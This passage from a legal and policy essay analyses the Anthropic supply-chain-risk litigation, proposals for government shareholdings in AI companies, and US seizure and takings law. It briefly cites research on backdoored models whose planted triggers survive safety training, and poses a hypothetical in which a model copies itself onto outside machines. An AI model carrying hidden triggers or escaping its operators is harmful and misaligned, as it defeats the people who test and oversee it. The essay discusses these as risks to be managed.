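| Did officials retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words: Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in the post that ordered its designation, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because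 Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still have won by showing that it would have made the designation even if Anthropic had stayed silent. It argued that the contract dispute alone would have led to the designation. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years without raising a security concern. Government lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. On that reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

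Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that many software suppliers could deliver a compromised version, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

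Testing is less reassuring than that reply implies. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model with a planted trigger could behave normally until it encountered the trigger, and that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The Pentagon could reasonably worry about such behaviour in any company's model, but it had no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to plant it.

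The procedure was also flawed. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Lin found only standard phrases in the record. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic lost only some claims against particular agencies and its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

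The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

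In September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, citing the refusals built into the model and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an operation abroad. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

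The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. A court could reasonably find that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under one law and still count it as "any person" under the other. But the judges drew opposite conclusions about free speech and fair procedure from largely the same events. This is partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, whose breadth and angry tone were the best evidence of an intent to punish. The appeals court was reviewing only a narrower exclusion from military supply.

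### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

Under § 4713, a supply chain risk is the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Nobody claimed that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, so the result depended heavily on how broadly the judges read "manipulate" and "deny".

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group, explains that the majority took "manipulate" in the neutral sense of "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic controls how Claude works and declines to allow some uses, so on these definitions it poses a supply chain risk even with the best intentions, because the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

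Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a certainty, not just a risk, as soon as it can and will enforce a contract limit that the department considers unreasonable.

Each side has some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But readers normally interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the words before it, and "sabotage" suggests hostile intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of what Congress said about the law also contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions.

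Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's covers so much ordinary business. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program licensed for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The company has used its control of the product to decline a use, which is a supply chain risk under the majority's definitions. The government could answer that officials must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing milder is reasonably available. Those conditions would prevent an exclusion over the mapping program, but only if judges are willing to check the findings.

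On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court apparently had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

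### A buyer's choice or a means of control

Any customer may refuse a product whose terms it dislikes, and an army has better reasons than most to be demanding, because it needs to know that its software will carry out orders during a battle. Even Lin (2026), in the injunction that first suspended the government's measures, did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from switching to another supplier. But ending one contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military, which is why the department says it needed a wider exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier were reason enough.

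The case for calling it control begins with the ultimatum. Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it signed his terms, but signing a contract would not make a potential saboteur safe. An exclusion that a company can avoid by conceding in a negotiation works as a penalty. The designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to customers other than the government. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company, which estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

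In court, the government described a much narrower measure than the one Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers said the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But a contractor with a large military business may drop a supplier rather than risk misjudging which uses are allowed. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

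The government would clearly have been acting as a buyer if it had cancelled Anthropic's contract or told contractors to keep Claude out of military systems. Forbidding those contractors to deal with Anthropic at all was an attempt to control the company. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to classify because it covers only military supply, but being able to threaten it gives a department more bargaining power than its budget alone would.

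By October the exclusion had not succeeded in directing how Claude is used, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court. The government, meanwhile, had not treated the company as dangerous. In April, news reports said that the NSA had begun using Mythos, while the White House discussed working with the company on more projects.

The boycott would fail the proportionality test. Reliable military software is a legitimate aim, but banning Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors does not make that software more reliable. The narrower exclusion does serve the aim, since it removes a model that might refuse to do the work. The government would still have to show that ordinary contract terms could not keep Claude out of contractors' products, and Lin found no evidence in the record she reviewed that officials had considered such alternatives.

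The dispute also complicates the democratic argument for state control. Mass surveillance can make people afraid to speak, organise or vote as they wish, so Anthropic's limit on it protected democratic stability from possible misuse of Claude by the state. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and no evidence has emerged that it planned to spy on Americans with Claude. But if Amodei is right that the law is out of date, Congress has to fix it. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. A surveillance law would bind the Pentagon even if it avoided Anthropic's contractual limits by buying from a less demanding supplier.

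## Government shareholdings in AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI developer can influence it without issuing an order or winning a contract dispute, and can collect part of the profits. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman were all promoting some form of government shareholding, though with different aims.

### The proposals of 2026

| | Sanders's bill | Trump's remarks | OpenAI's reported offer |
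|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 50% of every class of shares | Not stated | 1% to 5% |
| How the state gets it | A tax that companies pay in new shares | Undecided; officials considered voluntary transfers | A donation |
| Votes | Full votes and board seats | Not stated | None reported |
| Who holds the shares | A federal fund under a seven-member commission | Undecided; children's accounts or a wealth fund | A public wealth fund |
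| Where the money goes | Payments to everyone, and public services | "The American people" | Households |
| Position in early December 2026 | No known progress since June | No known scheme | No known agreement |

Only Sanders has published a full text. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts revenue from data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large models, so both Nvidia and OpenAI would have to pay. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work, which would force Google to part with its AI laboratory.

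An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it appointed could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

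Senator Bernie Sanders' office promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. But the fund may not have the cash, because it could not sell its shares and would have to pay people from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Roll Call also reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies make no profit. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects no normal dividends "for a very long time".

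Trump's idea is much vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and gave his 2025 deal with the chip maker Intel as the model. The transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), contains nothing about votes. His advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, a new type of children's investment account, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Trump also announced a meeting with the heads of the AI companies, who learned of it from his remarks, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. The meeting had not taken place by mid-June.

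OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public on 2 July. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026), or about $125 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% a year would send each of them about $6. Altman wants every leading developer to give the same share. Even if all the companies in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate did so, each American would receive only about $100 a year.

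None of these plans is close to happening. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's talks who called them very preliminary, and adds that a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. The Intel deal did not need one because officials used money Congress had already provided for chip makers.

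The industry is divided. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he could not support a 50% stake but backed the general idea, while executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole plan. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. The company is open to sharing the wealth, however. Its June policy framework mentions sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens, and Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies to support people if the demand for labour falls permanently.

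### Income without control, and control without income

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and to a vote. A company can separate these rights by issuing non-voting shares, whose owners can profit from the business but have no say in running it.

Voting shareholders elect the directors and approve major changes such as mergers, but even they do not decide whether to release a model. The directors appoint the chief executive, who normally decides on training and release. A board seat is more useful to a government than a few percent of the votes, because a director sees confidential information and can ask the board to stop a launch.

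Intel and US Steel show that a government's income from a company can be largely separate from its control over that company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* recounts that in August 2025 the US government turned grants for Intel into shares at $20.47 each. It received 9.9% of the company and became the largest shareholder. Under the terms Intel announced, however, the government got no board seat or special access to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. The shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, but the investment gave the government almost no control over which chips Intel makes.

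By contrast, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government took one golden share that pays nothing but lets the president veto moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing some plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. Press reports said Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use the veto.

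A golden share in an AI developer could give the government holding it a veto over releasing a model or publishing its weights. Chinese state investors already hold special shares in some technology companies. In the United States, officials would need the developer's consent or some form of leverage, such as the power they had to block a foreign takeover of US Steel.

The wording of a veto also matters. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not tell when the government would use it. On the same day the court upheld Belgian golden shares in two energy companies. Those vetoes covered particular gas and pipeline assets. The Belgian government had to meet fixed deadlines and give written reasons, and its decisions could be challenged in court. A veto over "models that threaten the national interest" would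 resemble the French share, while one that applied only after independent testers had found a specified hacking ability would be closer to the Belgian ones.

### What 10 and 50 percent would mean

Suppose a company has *N* shares and issues *x* new ones to the state. The state then owns the fraction *s* = *x*/(*N* + *x*), which rearranges to

*x* = *N* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

The results below are for a company worth $1 trillion, with one billion shares at $1,000 each, if the state pays nothing and the company's total value does not change.

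| | State holds 10% | State holds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 111 million | 1 billion |
| Value of the state's stake | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Value of each share afterwards | $900 | $500 |
| Stake of a founder who had 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Further votes the state needs for a majority | Just over 40% of the total | One |

This loss of value and votes is called dilution. Shareholders keep their shares, but at 50% they lose half the value and votes they had, which is why critics call Sanders's tax confiscation. If the state instead paid the market price for a 10% stake, it would put $111 billion into the company. The shares would still be worth $1,000, and the founder would lose votes but no money. Few governments could afford to buy stakes this way in companies this valuable.

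Under the bill, the tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares, including shares for its staff, although Sanders describes it as one-time. After the first payment, the company in the example has two billion shares worth $500 each. If it then sells $10 billion of new shares to investors, it must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $1,010 billion. The new shares account for $20 billion of that, which leaves $990 billion for the two billion old shares, or $495 each. Private owners hold half of the old shares, so they lose $5 billion for every $10 billion the company raises. This would be very expensive for developers that depend on outside money to buy chips.

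A state with 10% of the votes could not by itself make any decision about a model. It could question the directors at the annual meeting and propose resolutions, most of which would not bind the company. If it also had a board seat, it would learn what the safety tests had found, but the other directors could outvote its representative.

A 50% stake could give the state nearly all the powers of an owner without a full buyout. The state could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, and could usually pass what it wanted, since it would win whenever even one other shareholder failed to vote. It could choose most of the board, and through the board replace the chief executive, cancel a training run, delay a release or accept a military contract. The company would keep the model weights, but its new managers could give officials a copy.

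The two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their directors in less straightforward ways than in the example. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so a 5% holding of ordinary shares would not elect any of them. Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose most of its board through a special class of shares. Sanders's bill covers every class, so the state would receive half of those shares too. That might be enough for the state to block the trust's choices, but not to replace them.

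### Whether the state would favour its own company

The main objection to government shareholdings is that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the state's shares, and a government buyer may prefer a supplier that the state partly owns. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) make this argument in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They count more than 20 companies in which the administration has acquired stakes since 2025.

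European telephone companies provide good evidence for this. In the late 1990s, many governments still owned large parts of the former monopolies, and new competitors had to pay these companies regulated prices to connect calls. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) compared 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. Competitors paid more where the state owned more of the former monopoly, but the effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

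Enforcement of American environmental law supports the same conclusion. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities, such as power plants and water utilities, broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. But governments owned these facilities outright, and the owner was often a city regulated by a state agency, so the finding may not apply to a small federal stake in a private company.

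General Motors is a more doubtful example. The Treasury owned about 61% of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. In 2010, federal safety regulators decided not to investigate airbag failures in GM cars, which engineers later traced to a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths. But they had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, and an official inquiry blamed poor data and weak analysis.

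The money at stake would give a government little reason to let a launch go ahead. If blocking the launch reduced the value of a trillion-dollar company by 10%, a state with a tenth of the shares would lose $10 billion, a small fraction of 1% of yearly federal spending. Pressure from voters could matter more. If the shares were held in millions of children's accounts, parents would see the loss on their statements and could blame the officials who blocked the launch. Trump seems to be counting on a similar effect, since he told reporters that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success.

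A company may also offer shares in the hope of better treatment. News of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 models, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described it to Axios as a "political move" to gain favour. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) more bluntly treats government stakes as a cut that Trump demands for leaving companies alone. The timing proves little, because Altman first suggested the idea to Trump early in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Still, a government should not accept $42 billion of shares from a company while deciding whether to allow its launch.

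The Decoder warns that the state, as a shareholder, would have a reason to rescue the company if it later got into trouble. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but it does not stop Congress from paying for one with other money.

### Independent funds, passive shares and equal stakes

One reply is to put the shares in a fund that politicians do not run. The usual model is Norway's oil fund, which the central bank manages. It may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a company, and it invests only abroad, so Norway seldom regulates the companies in which the fund holds shares. But an American AI fund would hold shares in companies that the US government regulates. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven points to another difference: Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that their governments already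 owned or controlled.

Sanders's commission has some useful protections. Its members would serve five-year terms, publish their votes and hold no AI shares, and no more than four of the seven could come from one party. The president could dismiss them only for cause, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The selection process is a bigger weakness. The president would have to choose members from lists, four drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House, so a party that held Congress and the White House would control every list. The telephone study also suggests that insulating the regulator may matter more than insulating the fund.

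Passive shares, which either carry no votes or come with an agreement limiting how the owner votes, would keep officials from running the company. The state would still have an incentive to regulate the company leniently, because it gains when the company does.

If the government held equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman proposes, those stakes would give it no reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic. They would still give it a reason to protect all the developers from newcomers, foreign competitors and strict rules. The developers might also compete less with each other. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute the result. To protect competition, Sanders's bill would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors.

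A fund with all three features would give the state income and little else. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, thinks there is a simpler way to get that income: "JUST. TAX. THEM." Shares have one advantage over a tax on profits, because they can gain value years before a company makes a profit. But a fund that cannot sell its shares has to wait for dividends, which come from the same profits that the state could tax.

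### Which threats a shareholding would reduce

Payments from a fund could ease anger about AI wealth, and perhaps about lost jobs, though a thousand dollars would not replace a salary. A government would find it hard to justify a shareholding meant to protect democratic stability in this way under the third question of the proportionality test, because it could raise and distribute the same money through taxes and unemployment benefits without gaining any power over a chatbot.

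Voting shares are better suited to the danger that one executive becomes too powerful. Halving a founder's votes and enabling directors to dismiss him would limit his power directly, which a tax would not. Directors could also find out whether the owner had secretly told the chatbot to favour a candidate. But politicians would choose the commissioners who appoint the directors, and the directors could give the chatbot their own instructions, a risk that independent inspection would avoid.

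Government shareholdings are a slow way to counter hacking. A golden share might let officials stop a launch in an evening, but only at a company that had issued one, whereas a stop order under a general law would apply to every developer in the country.

A large voting stake would make it easier for the government itself to misuse a company's AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because its directors did not answer to the government. If federal appointees had controlled the board, they could have voted to drop the limit on mass surveillance, and there would have been no designation for a court to review.

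## Seizure and full public ownership

A government that wants full control of an AI developer can try to take the company, or the parts it needs, without the owners' consent. Under the leading case on presidential authority, which involved the steel industry, an American president cannot do this just because he thinks the country needs it. He must have authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government must also pay the owners.

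### Truman and the steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. Truman reported to Congress twice, but Congress took no action.

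The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government argued that a president has "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

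Two statutes let the government take property, but Truman had not met their conditions. His lawyers called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Truman's command of the armed forces did not help him either, because Black considered keeping factories open "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

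### A takeover with, without and against Congress

Later judges have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president has all his own power plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger will probably lose.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
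3. If the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed Truman in the last category. Congress had already passed laws on seizing plants that refused government orders, on condemning property, and on strikes that threatened the economy, but Truman had used none of them.

If Congress passed a law letting the president take over any developer whose model showed a specified hacking ability in independent tests, a seizure that followed the law would be unlikely to fail under *Youngstown*. The company could still demand compensation, and it might have a free-speech claim if officials rewrote its model's political answers.

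A president acting without such a law would have the strongest legal case in a short emergency. If a developer reported that its model had copied itself onto outside machines, and federal agents took over its data centres until engineers had removed the copies, a judge might well let them finish. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed a president to suspend private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But Congress has never similarly accepted the seizure of software companies, so the president's case would weaken the longer the seizure lasted.

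The company could also point to the several seizure laws still in force and argue, as Jackson did, that Congress has already decided when seizure is allowed. The government could reply that those laws are about getting supplies for the military, while the president is trying to contain a danger. That is a better argument than Truman had, though it hardly justifies keeping the company afterwards.

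The president would almost certainly lose in court if he took over an AI developer after Congress had debated an AI law and voted down a takeover clause. He could also lose if he used a seizure law for something it didn't authorize. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), discussed in Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, Congress had authorized the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. A captain following the president's instructions seized a ship coming from a French port, and the Court held the captain liable for damages. A law allowing seizures to fill military orders would be equally weak support for taking over a data centre to keep a chatbot off the market.

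The Trump administration's shareholdings have avoided these problems because, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out, the companies consented.

Jackson's reason for caution is relevant to the democratic argument for control. He suspected that the founders knew emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's constitution after the First World War let the president suspend rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler made the suspension permanent. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

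### The seizure laws that survive

Congress let the Defense Production Act's general power to seize property lapse in 1953. The closest surviving laws are older and narrower.

| Law | When the president can use it | What the government can take | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Military Selective Service Act | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces; no war is necessary | The company's plant, mine or other facility, to produce what it ordered | A data centre plausibly, if the developer owns it; a model doubtfully |
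| Industrial mobilization law | War, or imminent war, and a refused order | A plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" | As above |
| Section 706, Communications Act: radio | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and some other transmitting devices | Neither |
| Section 706, Communications Act: wires | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Network links; a data centre only on a broad reading; a model no |

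Section 18, titled *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, dates from 1948. It lets the president order goods from any company able to make them, provided Congress has authorized those goods exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses, does not give the order priority, or supplies the wrong quantity or quality, the government can take over its facility and run it until the government has what it needs. Wilfully refusing to give the order priority or fill it on time is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

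Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could in theory have used section 18 when Anthropic refused his terms in February 2026. For an order above $25 million, he would first have had to notify two congressional committees and wait 60 days while Congress was in session. The section also lets either chamber veto the order, but the Supreme Court found such one-chamber vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. A court would then have had to decide whether Claude counts as "articles or materials". In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital files. Judges could read section 18 differently, but Anthropic would have cited the case.

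Even a successful seizure might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Section 18 covers only a facility "of such person", and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies. Officials could have run the facility to produce what they had ordered, but the section would not have let them decide what the public version of Claude tells voters. Seizing a building would not have removed the refusals trained into the model either.

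The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision is similar but applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. Its phrase "necessary supplies" is looser than "articles or materials", so a government at war might prefer this law to obtain software. It still allows the government to seize only plants, not companies.

Congress wrote Section 706 for communications networks and added the power over wire communication in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. If the president proclaims a threat of war, he can close a wire communication facility or put a federal department in charge of it. The power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner. The president decides how much the government owes the facility's owner. An owner who disagrees receives 75% of that amount and can sue for more.

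The chips in a data centre compute answers, which is different from transmitting them. A government lawyer could still argue that the data centre is part of the communications system because questions arrive and answers leave by cable, but that argument would make every office with an internet connection a wire facility. The president has a better case for cutting the data centre's connection, which would take the model offline without giving the government the weights.

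A threat to an election would not trigger most of these laws. The vague phrase "other national emergency" might cover such a threat, but the law that uses it applies to radio transmitters.

### The bill that mentions nationalization

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the programme would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

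The Cairo Review attributes the phrase to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. According to her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her March 2026 draft contains a programme with the same name, so she may have copied the clause. The summary does not mention nationalization.

The clause would authorize only a study. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for including even nationalization among the options. Other parts of the bill would transfer more power immediately. Developers would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release an advanced system until they complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. If the department already held a copy of the weights,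 a later takeover would be much easier. Like Sanders's shareholding bill, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What the government would owe

The Takings Clause applies even to a takeover that Congress has authorized, but its public-use requirement is easy to meet. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the city expected economic growth. Taking over an AI system to prevent cyberattacks or protect a vote would surely count as public use.

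Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. A government that copies a model's weights and leaves the company running might therefore owe much less than one that takes the whole business.

Ackerman would give the owners of AI companies "$20 and bus fare". He acknowledges that he learned from a reader that France paid huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. France's Constitutional Council had blocked the first version of the nationalization law in January 1982, partly because it paid shareholders too little. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, property scholars who disagree about much else, as agreeing that the American duty to compensate must at least cover outright confiscation.

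Buying a developer worth $1 trillion outright would cost five times what Congress spends on research and development each year, which Schneier and Sanders put at roughly $200 billion. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, the interest alone would be $40 billion a year, a fifth of that budget. The government would own a valuable company in return, but it would also have to pay for the next model. Fortune (2026) describes the leading developers as burning tens of billions of dollars a year.

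Now suppose that Congress considers banning the training of more advanced models. Investors think the developer would be worth only $100 billion under a ban, because it could sell nothing better than its existing models. If they put the chance of a ban at *p*, the company's value in billions of dollars is

*V* = (1 − *p*) × 1,000 + *p* × 100.

| Chance of a ban | Market value | Years of federal research spending |
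|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 billion | 5 |
| 20% | $820 billion | 4.1 |
| 40% | $640 billion | 3.2 |
| 100% | $100 billion | 0.5 |

A government could therefore save $900 billion by banning the company's work before buying the company. But in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking itself. A government that threatened the ban just to lower the price would still owe $1 trillion.

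A ban with a purpose independent of the seizure can lower the price the government owes for a system, because an ordinary buyer would take the ban into account. The government might not owe anything for the ban itself. During the Second World War, the federal government closed gold mines it considered nonessential, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines. By this reasoning, a genuine safety ban could eliminate most of a developer's value without compensation.

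Judges would examine whether the government meant to obey its own ban. If nobody could train more advanced models, the state would gain little from buying a company that used to train them. If the law exempted a government laboratory, the ban would look much more like the first step of a takeover, and the price would probably return to $1 trillion.

### Renting a company by force

The government can also take over a business temporarily. In May 1943 it seized most American coal mines to prevent a strike. It made mine managers act as its agents and had placards posted reading "United States Property!" The Pewee Coal Company's mine had lost about $36,000 by the time the government returned it in October. The lower court attributed $2,241 of that loss to government operation, mainly because of a wage increase that federal officials had recommended.

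In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government's seizure of a coal mine was a taking and upheld the payment of $2,241 to the company, but no five justices agreed on the reason for the payment. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that a government running a business should keep the profits and bear the losses, like any owner. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for the losses it caused.

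In AI, that disagreement would involve billions of dollars. Suppose the government ran a developer for six months and it lost $10 billion, when it would have lost $8 billion under its own managers. The government would owe $10 billion on Black's view and $2 billion on Reed's. It would normally also owe fair rent for the business, though Pewee had not shown that its mine had any rental value.

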